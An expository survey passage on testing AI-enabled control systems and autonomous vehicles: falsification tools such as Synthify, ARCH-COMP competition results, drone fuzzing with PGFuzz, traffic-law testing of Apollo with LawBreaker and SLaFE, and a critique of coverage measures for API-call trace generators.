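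*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to test neural networks with coverage. The loop resembles greybox fuzzing, except that an input is worth mutating if it adds coverage of the network's behaviour instead of the program's code. FalsifAI uses its coverage criteria to guide the search for a violation. If lowering the robustness leads only to a local minimum, coverage can direct the search toward inputs that make the network behave differently.

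Zhang, Lyu and Paolo Arcaini first tried the idea on an adaptive cruise control system, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. *Time-Aware Coverage Criteria for Testing of AI-Enabled Hybrid Control Systems* reports that adding coverage raised the share of searches that found a violation. This preliminary result from one system is only modest evidence, but a larger evaluation of the finished tool also favoured the idea. The method needs access to the network's internal activity, which testers may not have if the controller was bought from a supplier.

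### Searching on an imitation of the controller

Running a neural network thousands of times is slow. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, measured this on a simulated car that has to stay on the road. Running the network took 79 percent of the time in 50 searches with PSY-TaLiRo (another spelling of Ψ-TaLiRo), and simulating the car took only 14 percent. Their tool, Synthify, replaces the network with a much simpler program. For the car it is a single line,

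δ = 0.207η − 0.313d − 0.272

where η is the angle between the car and the road, d is its distance from the centre, and δ is the steering command. Synthify starts with random coefficients and repeatedly adjusts them to bring the program's outputs closer to the network's. The imitation is rough. Over eight systems, the outputs differed by 19 percent of their range on average.

Synthify then searches for violations on the imitation. When it finds an input that makes the imitation break a rule, it runs the same input on the real network and reports a violation if the network breaks the rule too. Otherwise, it uses that input to adjust the coefficients and continues searching. Such adjustments were needed only about twice per 50 searches.

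Synthify also handles rules with several parts. The car's rule sets four limits, a maximum angle and a maximum distance on each side, and breaking any of them is a violation. In 50 searches, PSY-TaLiRo broke both angle limits but neither distance limit. Synthify targets one limit at a time. With probability 0.9 it picks the limit at random, and otherwise it picks the one that earlier searches came closest to breaking.

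Shi and colleagues compared the two tools on eight systems, including balancing poles, a quadcopter and platoons of cars. They repeated each experiment ten times.

| Measure | PSY-TaLiRo | Synthify |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that found a violation | 54.5% | 100% |
| Violations found in ten minutes | 42 | 330 |
| Limits broken at least once | 35.3% | 83.9% |
| Time for 50 searches (five systems) | 543 s | 97 s |
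| Time to find one violation (five systems) | 33.2 s | 2.6 s |

The averages combine very different results across the eight systems. PSY-TaLiRo already succeeded in at least 96 percent of searches on four of them. It never succeeded on three others, and the timings exclude those three. Most of the difference in the time to find one violation comes from a platoon of four cars, where PSY-TaLiRo took 129 seconds and Synthify took one second. Without the platoon, Synthify was about three times as fast as PSY-TaLiRo, rather than nearly thirteen times as fast.

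Shi and colleagues started from a published set of 15 systems and dropped seven of them because those seven had never broken a rule in earlier experiments. Synthify's success rate of 100 percent on the other eight is therefore weak evidence of how well it would find a rare violation in a well-made controller.

The imitation accounts for most of the improvement in success. When Shi and colleagues removed it, the success rate fell to 51.7 percent and 50 searches took 781 seconds. The number of searches stayed the same, so the lower success rate cannot be due to speed. A linear program may respond more smoothly than a network to changes in the input, leaving fewer flat regions and local minima, but the experiment did not test this. Removing the choice of limits left the success rate at 100 percent but cut the share of limits broken from 84 to 46 percent.

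Synthify worked best at its usual setting, which chooses limits almost at random. Averaged over the eight systems, it broke 89 percent of the limits at this setting, 81 percent when it always chose at random, and 59 percent when it always pursued the most promising limit (the paper's own averages are slightly higher).

Synthify succeeded in every search on the response rule about returning to within 2 metres of the centre, while PSY-TaLiRo succeeded in two thirds of them. Synthify also succeeded in every search on larger versions of three of the networks. But all of these controllers take a handful of numbers as input, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a linear program would struggle to imitate a network that takes camera images. Once a linear program replaces the network, simulating the physical system takes up 66 percent of Synthify's time. ARIsTEO, an ARCH-COMP tool for systems whose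 simulations take hours, imitates the whole system instead of just the controller.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

ARCH-COMP allows a broader comparison than a paper in which one tool's developers choose the rival. Each tool gets ten attempts at a requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt, and an independent program reruns many of the reported violations. In 2026, the neural-network controller with the most comparable results was the one for the magnet. It must meet the requirement that if the magnet strays too far from the requested height, it comes back within two seconds and then stays close for a full second. A second version allows a larger error, which makes the requirement harder to violate.

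| Tool | Standard version: successes, mean simulations | Larger error: successes, mean simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 of 10, 277 | no result |
| ARIsTEO | 10 of 10, 129 | 4 of 10, 358 |
| ATheNA | 10 of 10, 53 | 1 of 10, 305 |
| ForeSee | 10 of 10, 127 | 5 of 10, 809 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 of 10, 76 | 0 of 10 |
| GLLMPro | 10 of 10, 158 | 10 of 10, 170 |

The means count only successful attempts, and the checking program did not confirm the figures for ARIsTEO and ATheNA. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 competition, in which a tool called FReaK succeeded in all ten attempts on both versions, after 37 and 534 simulations on average. FReaK did not enter in 2026.

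GLLMPro, the most reliable tool on the harder version, uses a language model, GPT-5, as its optimiser. GPT-5 receives the requirement, a description of the inputs, and the robustness of every earlier attempt, and proposes up to eight new inputs at a time. On the transmission benchmark, GLLMPro's first simulation violated the requirement that the car stay below 120 in all ten attempts. Anyone who knows what a throttle does could guess that input, and the prompts kept the original signal names. GPT-5 may also have seen these public benchmarks in training. Its success on the magnet is more informative than on the car because the right sequence of heights is less obvious, but a test on unpublished systems would be stronger evidence.

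Many of the requirements are easy to violate. Random sampling with the fixed input format violated 15 of the 29 in all ten attempts, so a high success rate on this set may be weak evidence that the guidance helps. Khandait and colleagues name no winner because no tool was best throughout and some needed time-consuming tuning for each requirement.

The 2025 competition added five synthetic systems built from recurrent neural networks, whose outputs depend on earlier inputs as well as the current one. No tool found a violation of the rule for the second system, SB2, in either year, and neither report shows whether one exists.

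### When a search finds nothing

A failed search shows only that the tool, with the settings used, found no violation within its budget. A violation may still exist, as results for a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent network show. The condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from the 30th to the 35th second. In 2025, when tools could choose the shape of the input, FReaK found a violation in all ten attempts, after an average of 45 simulations. Every other tool tested on this problem used up its 1,500 simulations without finding one. In 2026, FReaK was absent and no tool found a violation.

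Part-X, an algorithm within Ψ-TaLiRo, is meant to give information even when a search finds no violation. It divides the possible inputs into regions, estimates the robustness in each, and gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of inputs that break the rule. For the condenser with freely shaped inputs, both ends of the interval were zero to the printed precision. The interval was also zero for a rule about the gaps between five cars in a line, even though Part-X had found violations of that rule in all ten attempts with the fixed input format. Inputs that break a rule can be so rare that their estimated share rounds to zero. This share also differs from the chance of a violation in use, because real drivers do not choose throttle positions uniformly at random.

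A proof of safety has to cover every permitted input. ARCH-COMP has a separate category for tools that attempt such proofs for neural-network controllers, and Sasaki et al. (2026) report on four of these tools and 12 benchmarks. Such a tool typically calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach, and the system is safe if the region contains no unsafe state. The calculation needs the network's weights and equations for the physical system, whereas falsification needs only a simulator.

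## Testing drones and driving software against policies and traffic law

The magnet controller in ARCH-COMP has a single input, whereas a drone's control software has more than a thousand settings and commands, and the rules for a car come from legislation. Fuzzers for drones and cars use the same search loop as falsification tools, but developers also need to know whether the situations they find could occur outside the simulator and whether the vehicle was at fault. For example, a collision with a simulated pedestrian who appears one metre in front of a moving car doesn't reveal a fault that developers could repair.

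### Safety policies for drones

In *PGFUZZ*, Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2021) tested ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi, which they describe as the three most popular flight-control programs. All three are hand-written and compute motor commands from the difference between the drone's desired and measured state, so the findings do not concern learned components.

The rules came from the programs' manuals and from comments in their source code. Kim and colleagues wrote 56 policies in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to LTL. For example, a PX4 drone that loses its GPS signal must switch to a fail-safe mode after a delay that the user can set:

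□(GPS_lost → ◇[0, delay + k] failsafe)

The extra time k allows for the software's reaction time. If a manual gives no deadline, PGFuzz puts the drone into the situation 100 times with random inputs and uses the longest time as the deadline. Drones in brake mode took up to 12.7 seconds to stop, so the policy allows them that long. This avoids false alarms, but because the limit is based on how the software already behaves, it may be longer than a safe stop should take.

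The parachute policy needs no such measurement. ArduPilot's manual sets four conditions for opening the parachute. The motors must be armed, the drone must not be in either of two acrobatic flight modes, it must not be climbing, and it must be above a minimum altitude. With h for altitude, the policy is

□(parachute → (armed ∧ ¬acrobatic ∧ hₜ ≤ hₜ₋₁ ∧ hₜ > h_min))

### Finding the inputs that matter

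ArduPilot has 1,140 configuration parameters and 58 user commands, and its simulator adds 168 environmental factors such as wind. Most of these inputs have no effect on any given policy. For instance, 132 of the parameters only control an on-screen display. PGFuzz therefore identifies which inputs can affect each policy before it starts fuzzing.

For parameters, PGFuzz follows the data through the source code. The ground temperature setting is on the parachute policy's list because ArduPilot uses it to calculate altitude. The effect of wind doesn't appear in the source code because wind acts on the drone through physics. For commands and environmental factors, PGFuzz changes each one in the simulator, records the drone's state for a minute, and checks whether the readings vary more than in an undisturbed flight. It also looks for inputs that work only after another input, such as the parachute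 command, which does nothing until a parameter enables the parachute.

For ArduPilot, this left 209 parameters and 150 commands and environmental factors.

### A parachute that opens during a climb

PGFuzz gives each part of a policy its own distance, which is positive when that part of a violation is present. For the parachute policy, P₁ is 1 if the parachute is open and −1 if it is closed. P₂ and P₃ are likewise 1 or −1 for disarmed motors and for an acrobatic mode. The other two parts are numerical:

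P₄ = (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)/hₜ, which is positive when the drone is climbing

P₅ = (h_min − hₜ)/h_min, which is positive when it is too low

The global distance combines them, and a negative value means a violation:

−min(P₁, max(P₂, P₃, P₄, P₅))

Kim and colleagues give an example in which the minimum altitude is 100 metres, the motors are armed and the drone stays out of the acrobatic modes.

| Step | Altitude (m) | Parachute | P₄ | P₅ | Global distance | Next input |
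|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | closed | 0 | 0.06 | 1 | wind speed 5 |
| 2 | 95 | closed | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | open parachute |
| 3 | 95 | closed | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | more throttle |
| 4 | 99 | closed | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 | wind speed 5 |
| 5 | 104 | closed | 0.05 | −0.04 | 1 | open parachute |
| 6 | 106 | open | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.02 | none |

The global distance stays at 1 until the parachute opens, so PGFuzz guides the search with the separate distances instead. When more throttle raises P₄, PGFuzz stores that choice and repeats it the next time it randomly picks the throttle. At step 2, ArduPilot ignores the parachute command because the drone is below 100 metres. At step 5, it opens the parachute even though the drone is climbing.

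When a user opens the parachute by hand, ArduPilot checks only that the drone is high enough and does not enforce the other three conditions. In another simulation, PGFuzz opened the parachute during a flip, and the drone lost control and hit the ground six seconds later. The same could happen to a real drone if a pilot sent the command at the wrong moment or an attacker forged it. ArduPilot's own manual requires the missing checks, but its developers had not replied to the bug report when the paper appeared.

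### What the 156 bugs were

PGFuzz found 156 previously unknown bugs in about 48 hours.

| Program | Policies | Bugs | Bugs that developers acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot | 30 | 103 | 79 |
| PX4 | 21 | 36 | 27 |
| Paparazzi | 5 | 17 | 0 |

Temporal logic contributed less than the total of 156 bugs suggests. Ninety of the bugs crash the software and so violate the policy that a drone must keep sending signals to its ground station, but an ordinary crash oracle could recognise those. The other 66 make the drone fall, fly unsteadily or do something else that its manual rules out.

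The guidance was important for finding these 66. Kim and colleagues also ran versions that chose inputs at random, which found 63 bugs with the reduced list of inputs and 36 with the full list. All of those bugs were floating-point exceptions, a type of software crash. The team also asked the developers of RVFuzzer, an earlier tool that looks for unstable flight and deviations from the planned path, which of the 156 bugs it could find. The developers estimated that it could find 28, but nobody ran the two tools side by side.

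It is often debatable whether the software was at fault. An incorrect parameter value is enough to cause 120 of the bugs. Of the 106 bugs that developers acknowledged, 71 occur because ArduPilot does not check whether a value is within the range in its manual. The developers answered that users are responsible for choosing valid values, and that adding every check could use too much memory on small flight computers. They agreed that the software behaves as reported, but not that it should change. By publication, developers had fixed nine bugs and promised to fix 26 more.

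The clearest software fault is in PX4. An older version corrected a negative GPS delay, but developers removed that check while rewriting the fail-safe code. In the newer version, if the delay is negative, a drone that loses GPS while circling a point may never enter its fail-safe mode. In simulation, one drone drifted up to 70.5 metres off course in one direction. Drones often lose GPS among tall buildings, but the delay becomes negative only through a user's mistake or an attack. PX4's developers accepted the report.

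Kim and colleagues also removed violations that the fuzzer had caused in trivial ways. They excluded motor-stop commands and a simulator setting that turns off the engine, and they limited very acrobatic flying. PGFuzz filters out wind and sensor noise so that they do not distort its estimate of the last input's effect.

### Traffic law from the driver's point of view

Traffic laws govern what drivers do, but earlier test languages described the whole map, so a tester had to name each traffic light and vehicle and write a new formula for every scenario. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) introduced a language built on STL. Its basic facts describe the tested car's surroundings, such as the colour of the light ahead or whether a pedestrian with priority is in front, so the same formula works at any junction.

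They identified 60 rules in China's road traffic regulations that constrain a self-driving vehicle. They could express 57 of them but test only 24, mainly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings. One of the three they could not express requires drivers to follow the instructions of ferry staff.

Article 38 of the regulations forbids vehicles to pass a red light. A vehicle turning right may still pass if it does not hinder other vehicles or pedestrians. For a car that is not turning right, LawBreaker's formula is

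□((red ∧ (line(2) ∨ junction(2)) ∧ ¬right) → ◇[0,3](speed < 0.5))

Here line(2) and junction(2) mean that the stop line or the junction is within a distance of 2 ahead, and speed is in kilometres per hour. The car has three time steps to almost stop. The formula differs slightly from the law, because a car that crosses the line and stops in the junction within three steps satisfies the formula.

### From formula to score

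LawBreaker splits each formula into the different ways of breaking it. For the red-light formula there are two:

◇(red ∧ line(2) ∧ ¬right ∧ □[0,3](speed ≥ 0.5))

◇(red ∧ junction(2) ∧ ¬right ∧ □[0,3](speed ≥ 0.5))

Each of these describes a violation, so the usual meaning of robustness is reversed. A score of zero or more means the car has broken the law, and the fuzzer tries to raise the score.

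Suppose a true yes-or-no fact counts as 100 and a false one as −100. A car going straight reaches the line on red, and its speeds at that step and the next three are 12, 9, 6 and 3 km/h. The smallest margin over 0.5 km/h is 2.5, so the score at that moment is 2.5, which means the car has run the light. If the last speed were 0.3 km/h, the score would be −0.2, a near miss. If the light were green, the score would be −100 at any speed, so it would not guide the fuzzer toward changing the car's arrival time.

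The 24 testable laws produce 82 such targets. LawBreaker starts with 20 random scenarios and keeps the highest-scoring one for each target. It then mutates and combines these to create new scenarios, changing the positions and speeds of other road users, the weather and the time of day. Once a scenario reaches a target, the search drops that target and continues with the rest, so it does not keep collecting versions of the same violation.

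LawBreaker's guidance helped only a little. In six comparisons, each averaged over four runs, LawBreaker reached 0.75 to 4.75 more targets per run than random generation. In the closest comparison, LawBreaker reached an average of 24.5 targets and random generation reached 23.75.

### What Apollo did wrong

Sun and colleagues tested two versions of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo 6.0 broke 14 of the 24 laws and Apollo 5.0 broke 12. In one run, the car reached the stop line as the light turned yellow, hesitated, and then crossed on red. In others, it drove fast in heavy rain or fog, or hit a turning bus while overtaking because it misjudged the distance.

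According to Sun and colleagues, Apollo 6.0 uses a deep-learning model when making decisions, while 5.0 is entirely hand-written, and they attribute 6.0's more aggressive driving to the model. However, they did not test 6.0 without the model, and other changes between versions could also explain the difference. The tests did not measure Apollo's learned perception, because the simulator supplied the exact positions of all objects and neither version had to recognise anything from camera images.

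Some of the violations are doubtful because the formulas are stricter than the law. Article 38 allows vehicles to pass on green, but the formula requires them to start moving within two time steps if nothing with priority is ahead. In one case that Sun and colleagues list as inefficient driving, Apollo waits at a green light behind a stationary vehicle instead of overtaking it, though many human drivers would also wait.

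The yellow-light formula requires the car to stop if the light is yellow and the line is up to 3.5 ahead, which Sun and colleagues consider a safe distance. If the unit is metres, a car travelling at 40 km/h cannot stop before the line, because it needs about 7.7 metres even when braking at 8 m/s². It can satisfy the formula only by stopping beyond the line, possibly in the middle of the junction.

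The paper also reports 173 tests that "caused accidents", 77 with Apollo 5.0 and 96 with 6.0. LawBreaker counts a test as an accident if the car breaks a law and a collision happens in the same run. It does not check whether the violation caused the collision or whether another driver was to blame. The scenarios can also be strange. Vehicles must start on a lane or in a junction, but obstacles can appear anywhere, and the paper gives the example of a meteorite on a pedestrian crossing.

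### Pushing the car towards the forbidden area

More recent tools reach violations faster by searching over areas of road. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, describe one called SLaFE. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, extracts from each law the situation in which it applies and the area that the car must then stay out of, such as a crossing with a pedestrian on it. The score is

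|R_D ∩ R_T| / |R_D|

where R_D is the area the car can currently reach and R_T is the forbidden area. A car that can reach 100 square metres of road, 30 of them forbidden, scores 0.3. To raise the score, SLaFE adds vehicles that block the permitted part and changes the behaviour of vehicles that stand in the way of the forbidden part. It also groups similar laws, so that a promising scenario for one parking rule can help to break another.

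Liu and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 on three Chinese and seven American rules, with three CPU hours per method.

| Tool | Rules broken, out of 10 | Time for the red-light rule |
|---|---|---|
| LawBreaker | 2 | 33 min 53 s |
| ABLE | 3 | 13 min 32 s |
| VioHawk | 9 | 10 min 10 s |
| SLaFE | 10 | 3 min 24 s |

VioHawk also searches over areas of road, while ABLE uses formal rules like LawBreaker's. The times in the table favor SLaFE because it searches for all ten violations together, and Liu and colleagues count each rule's time from the moment SLaFE broke the previous one. Totals give a fairer comparison. SLaFE needed about 51 minutes for ten rules, while VioHawk's nine successful searches took about 81 minutes in total.

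Finding violations quickly is less useful if the car could not have avoided them, and SLaFE's score increases that risk. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when every place the car can reach is forbidden, so the car will break the rule however well it drives. SLaFE's algorithm saves every scenario in which the car breaks the law, without checking whether it had a lawful option. Some of the violations may be real faults in Apollo, but the count of ten out of ten does not separate these from violations the car could not have avoided.

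*ROMAN* (2026) instead tries to focus on the violations that matter most, using a language model to weight each law by how severe a violation would be and how often it would occur. A neural network then generates the scenarios. On average, the tool produced 7.91 percent more violations than ABLE and 55.96 percent more than LawBreaker, and it was the only one of the three to produce violations of every clause of the laws it was given. But the weights are a language model's estimates, and a scenario with a highly weighted violation may still be unrealistic, or the car may not be at fault.

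### Leaving the vehicle a way out

A test generator can guarantee that the tested system has a lawful option. *Synthesizing Reactive Test Environments for Autonomous Systems*, by Badithela, Graebener and colleagues, uses two LTL specifications. One describes the robot's task, and the other, which the robot does not know, describes the behavior the testers want to see. In the paper's simplest example, a robot starts in the middle of a corridor and has to reach either end, while the testers want it to visit two particular squares on the way. The generator places obstacles so that every route to a goal passes through both squares.

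It finds these obstacles by treating the possible routes as a network of pipes. It blocks flow that reaches a goal without the desired behaviour, while keeping as much of the remaining flow as possible. A route to the goal must also stay open throughout the test, even as new obstacles appear, so if the robot fails, the obstacles did not make its task impossible. The method works on a coarse map of discrete steps and does not cover braking distances or the movements of other drivers.

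In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with ordinary scenes of moving traffic, many of them from a generative model trained on recorded driving, and make the smallest change that satisfies an STL specification. In a typical scenario, another car, called the attacker, cuts in front of the tested car.

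The specification assigns each clause to one vehicle, and the clause can change only that vehicle's movements. The solver first moves the attacker into the path of a tested car that does not react. It then keeps the attacker's movements fixed and searches for a safe response, which may begin only after the attack has become visible. Without the assignment of clauses, the requirement that the tested car stay safe also moves the attacker away, which prevents the attack and reduces the share of valid scenarios from 71 to 1 percent.

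Separate programs check that the threat in each scenario is real, that the attacker stays on the road and away from third parties, and that the tested car's response avoids a collision (unless another car hits it from behind). Of 400 attempts, 284 passed. The solver computes the response using the attacker's whole path, so Zeng and colleagues also tried a simpler driver that continues as before until shortly after the attack begins and then brakes in lane. This driver avoided a collision in all 284 scenarios and never had to brake harder than 2 m/s².

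These scenarios are fair, but many are easy. When the car in front brakes, the median scenario requires the tested car to slow by only 0.5 m/s². Zeng and colleagues can raise the median to 2.0 m/s² by adding a stricter requirement to the specification. This reduces the number of valid scenarios from 73 to 64 out of 100, because fewer of the harder scenarios leave the car a safe way to respond.

To check realism, Zeng and colleagues compared the vehicles' accelerations with those in recorded traffic. The attacking vehicles differed from one set of recordings about six times as much as two random halves of that set differed from each other. For a second set, the difference was about eleven times as large. The researchers expected some difference because an attack is not typical driving. They also generated scenarios from a US government list of common pre-crash situations, which is better evidence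 that such situations occur. With a language model writing the specifications, their system produced valid scenarios for 11 types of situation, which together account for 46.9 percent of crashes.

Zeng and colleagues also tested learned planners, neural networks that choose a car's path from the positions of the vehicles around it. These planners failed more often on the generated scenarios than on the original scenes. The failures are better evidence of faults in the planners than a count of collisions, because each valid scenario has a known way to avoid failure. Training a planner further on the generated scenarios lowered its failure rate in critical situations, and the size of the reduction depended on the following distance the specification required. The tests do not cover end-to-end models, which drive from camera images or other sensor data, because the scenarios contain only vehicle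 paths.

### Do simulated failures happen on real vehicles?

Kim and colleagues report that they could use a real drone, a 3DR IRIS+ quadcopter, to reproduce every violation PGFuzz found. This is strong evidence if accurate, but they describe it in one sentence and give no results for individual flights. The claim is at least plausible for many of the bugs, such as missing range checks, because these are faults in the program and cause the same failure whether its readings come from a simulator or from real sensors.

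Badithela and colleagues ran their generated tests on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. This shows that such tests can work outside a simulator, but the researchers were not trying to reproduce failures found in simulation.

The evidence for cars is weaker. Sun and colleagues reproduced each problem at least three times, but only in simulation, and they acknowledge that the simulator itself may have caused some of them, for example through delays in communicating with Apollo. Many driving failures also depend on timing, so a difference of a few tenths of a second could create or remove a violation. The simulator also gave Apollo the exact position of every object, so the tests could not reveal failures in which a real car detects a pedestrian too late.

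## What coverage figures count

Testers can judge a search for violations by the violations it finds. LogiSafetyGen's generator produces only traces that obey the rules, so Song and colleagues judge it by coverage, the share of items on a list that appear in the traces. They use two lists, one of safety calls and one of pairs of calls, and neither includes the rules themselves.

### The figures for LogiSafetyGen

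For the first measure, the researchers listed by hand the calls in each domain that directly enforce safety. In the banking example, these would be `verify_identity` and `log_transfer`. Safety-call coverage is the share of these calls that appear at least once.

The second measure, adjacent transition coverage (ATC), concerns calls that come directly after one another:

ATC = (number of different adjacent pairs in the traces) / M²

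Here M is the number of calls available, so M² is the number of ordered pairs, including a call followed by itself. The bank has four calls, so it has 16 pairs. The full session `login`, `verify_identity`, `transfer`, `log_transfer` contains three of these pairs, so its ATC is 3/16, or about 19 percent.

In each domain, Song and colleagues compared 40 traces from their generator with 40 from GPT-5-mini.

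| Domain | Safety calls listed | Safety-call coverage, generator | Safety-call coverage, GPT-5-mini | ATC, generator | ATC, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-healthcare | 7 | 100% | 85.7% | 42.6% | 28.4% |
| Finance | 4 | 100% | 100% | 85.6% | 23.4% |
| Smart home | 10 | 100% | 80% | 63.3% | 30.1% |

According to the paper's text, the largest gain, from 23.4 to 85.6 percent, was in tele-healthcare. In its table, those figures are for finance, and tele-healthcare has the smallest gain.

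GPT-5-mini's gaps in safety-call coverage amount to only three calls. It missed one of seven in tele-healthcare, two of ten in the smart home and none in finance. Song and colleagues conclude that a model sampling likely text has difficulty including safety operations, but three missing calls are weak evidence for that, especially since the paper reports no repeated runs. A prompt that asked for every safety call by name might have produced the missing ones. Coverage also doesn't depend on the order of calls, so even the early-transfer trace, which breaks the precedence rule, scores 100 percent.

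The gaps in ATC are larger, but the comparison tests only one inexpensive model. It also lacks a random generator that respects the tools' preconditions but ignores the temporal rules, so the figures cannot show whether the logic increased variety.

### How high the figure can go

ATC divides by the total number of pairs, including pairs that can never occur. The bank's software rejects a second login, which rules out the four pairs that end in `login`. It also rejects a log entry unless a transfer has occurred since the last entry, so `log_transfer` cannot come directly after `login` or after itself. A seventh pair, `login` followed by `transfer`, can occur but breaks the precedence rule. Nine of the 16 pairs remain, so a suite of compliant traces can score at most 56 percent.

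A generator that ignored the precedence rule could reach ten pairs, or 63 percent. Temporal rules can only remove possible pairs, so a high ATC is not evidence that the rules helped.

The size of the suite also limits coverage. Forty traces of ten calls contain at most 40 × 9 = 360 distinct adjacent pairs. With 20 calls available, there are 400 possible pairs, so ATC cannot exceed 90 percent. With 30 calls, there are 900, and the limit falls to 40 percent. Song and colleagues don't report the length of their traces or the number of calls in each domain. The generator's lower score in tele-healthcare could therefore mean that its traces were less varied there, or only that the domain has more calls. Comparing the two methods within one domain is safer, provided their traces were about equally long.

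In a small domain the opposite problem arises, because a suite can reach the maximum too easily. This single session contains all nine of the bank's possible compliant pairs:

`login`, `verify_identity`, `verify_identity`, `transfer`, `transfer`, `log_transfer`, `transfer`, `verify_identity`, `log_transfer`, `verify_identity`

Forty copies of it would have the same ATC as 40 different sessions that together contain the nine pairs.

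ATC's most serious limitation for testing rules is that it counts only pairs of adjacent calls. The session `login`, `verify_identity`, `transfer`, `log_transfer`, `transfer`, `log_transfer` contains the same four distinct pairs as the same session cut off before its last call, but the shorter one leaves a transfer unlogged and so breaks the response rule. Similarly, if an agent makes ten lookups between a transfer and its log entry, no pair connects the two.

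### Where the measure came from

Song and colleagues took ATC from *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. That paper describes StateGen, which builds valid sequences of calls without using any regulatory rules. StateGen covers three sets of tools: five calls from a web service that stores user sessions, six operations on arrays of numbers in the PyTorch library, and six speech tools from the company ElevenLabs.

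StateGen uses a different measure to steer towards variety. For each possible next call, it finds the earlier call that last changed the data the new call would use. The two calls form a pair, however far apart they are. StateGen gives priority to calls that would create a pair it has never produced. If there are none, it favours pairs it has produced less often, so it is about four times as likely to pick a pair it has produced once as one it has produced four times.

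In a bank, such a measure would link a log entry to its transfer however many lookups came between them, because the entry needs the transfer's details. It could still miss the link between verification and transfer. If the bank's software never checks whether verification has happened, the transfer uses no data that `verify_identity` changed. An agent can break only the rules that the software does not enforce, and those rules may not show up in the data flow.

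Huang, Song and colleagues used ATC to compare StateGen with programs written by GPT-4.1, because many of those programs would not run correctly without changes and ATC needs only the order of calls in a program's text. They recommend it for an initial comparison of this kind. Counting from the text can favour the language model, because a pair of calls counts even if the second call would fail.

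The StateGen evaluation also included a baseline that the later paper lacks, a version of StateGen that chooses valid calls without guidance. This version also scored well above GPT-4.1. Guidance made coverage rise faster and, in the web service, found some pairs that the unguided version missed. Most of StateGen's advantage over GPT-4.1 therefore seems to come from choosing at random among valid calls, and the same may be true of LogiSafetyGen.

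The researchers built StateEval, a benchmark of 120 programming tasks, from StateGen's output. They generated 180 programs, each with five calls along any one path, and had GPT-4.1 describe them in ordinary language. They rejected 27 descriptions by hand and sampled 40 tasks per set of tools from the rest. The reference programs contain an average of 7.16 calls, counting both sides of any branch. The average in BigCodeBench, an earlier benchmark, is 3.68.

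GPT-4.1 solved 56 percent of the tasks on the first attempt, Gemini 2.5 Flash 45 percent, and three smaller or open models between 25 and 35 percent. GPT-4.1 solved 78 percent of the PyTorch tasks but less than 39 percent of the web-service tasks, although the web service has the fewest calls and so the fewest possible pairs. Huang, Song and colleagues suggest that models have seen many examples of PyTorch code and few of this service, and that the service requires handling data in more complex ways. The number of possible orders is evidently a poor guide to how hard a set of tools is for a language model.

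### Counting what a trace does to a rule

A measure closer to the rules can use the monitors that the generator already runs. The monitor for the bank's response rule has two states, "no entry due" and "entry due". A transition is a state together with the call that occurs in it. The software allows six:

- with no entry due: `login`, `verify_identity` or `transfer`
- with an entry due: `verify_identity`, `transfer` or `log_transfer`

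Transition coverage is the share of these six that a suite contains. The table shows how it differs from ATC for four sessions, each treated as its own suite. V stands for `verify_identity`, T for `transfer` and L for `log_transfer`. Every session begins with `login`.

| Calls after `login` | ATC | Transition coverage | Response rule triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| V V V | 2/16 (13%) | 2/6 (33%) | no |
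| V T L | 3/16 (19%) | 4/6 (67%) | yes |
| V T V T L | 4/16 (25%) | 6/6 (100%) | yes |
| V V T T L T V L V | 9/16 (56%) | 6/6 (100%) | yes |

The third session includes everything that can happen to the rule in six calls. The fourth reaches the maximum ATC, but its extra calls add nothing new to the log.

One transition in the precedence rule needs separate treatment: a transfer before any verification, which leads to the "violated" state. A generator of reference solutions must never produce this transition, so it does not belong in the denominator for a compliant suite, although it is the target when searching for violations.

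Transition coverage can also miss failures that depend on the length of a delay. An agent might log a transfer after one intervening call but fail to do so after twenty. Both traces use the same transitions, so a tester who cares about long delays would have to count delays of different lengths separately.

The last column of the table records the minimum that a test of a rule needs. The first session satisfies both rules vacuously. A tester can detect this by checking whether the event that triggers each rule occurs. That event is the transfer for the response rule and the restricted action for a precedence rule.

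Both published measures can look perfect even when many traces are vacuous. Suppose the generator produces bank sessions of exactly four calls. Only two such sessions are valid and compliant, the one with three verifications and the full session. After `login` and `verify_identity`, the generator is equally likely to draw another verification or a transfer, and that draw determines the session, so about 20 of 40 traces will contain no transfer. The suite will still almost certainly include both safety calls and every adjacent pair that compliant sessions of this length allow. Counting the traces that trigger each rule would reveal the problem, but Song and colleagues do not report that count.

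### Coverage and faults in ordinary code

Neither Song's team nor the StateGen team tested whether suites with higher ATC expose more faults in language models. Researchers have long studied the link between coverage and faults in ordinary code, and their results conflict.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random subsets from the developers' own tests, each with three to several thousand tests. To measure how well each subset detects faults, they counted how many mutants it caught. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small change, such as a reversed condition. Among subsets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and mutants caught was only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted no better than counting executed statements.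 Inozemtseva and Holmes advise developers to use coverage to find neglected parts of a program but not as a target.

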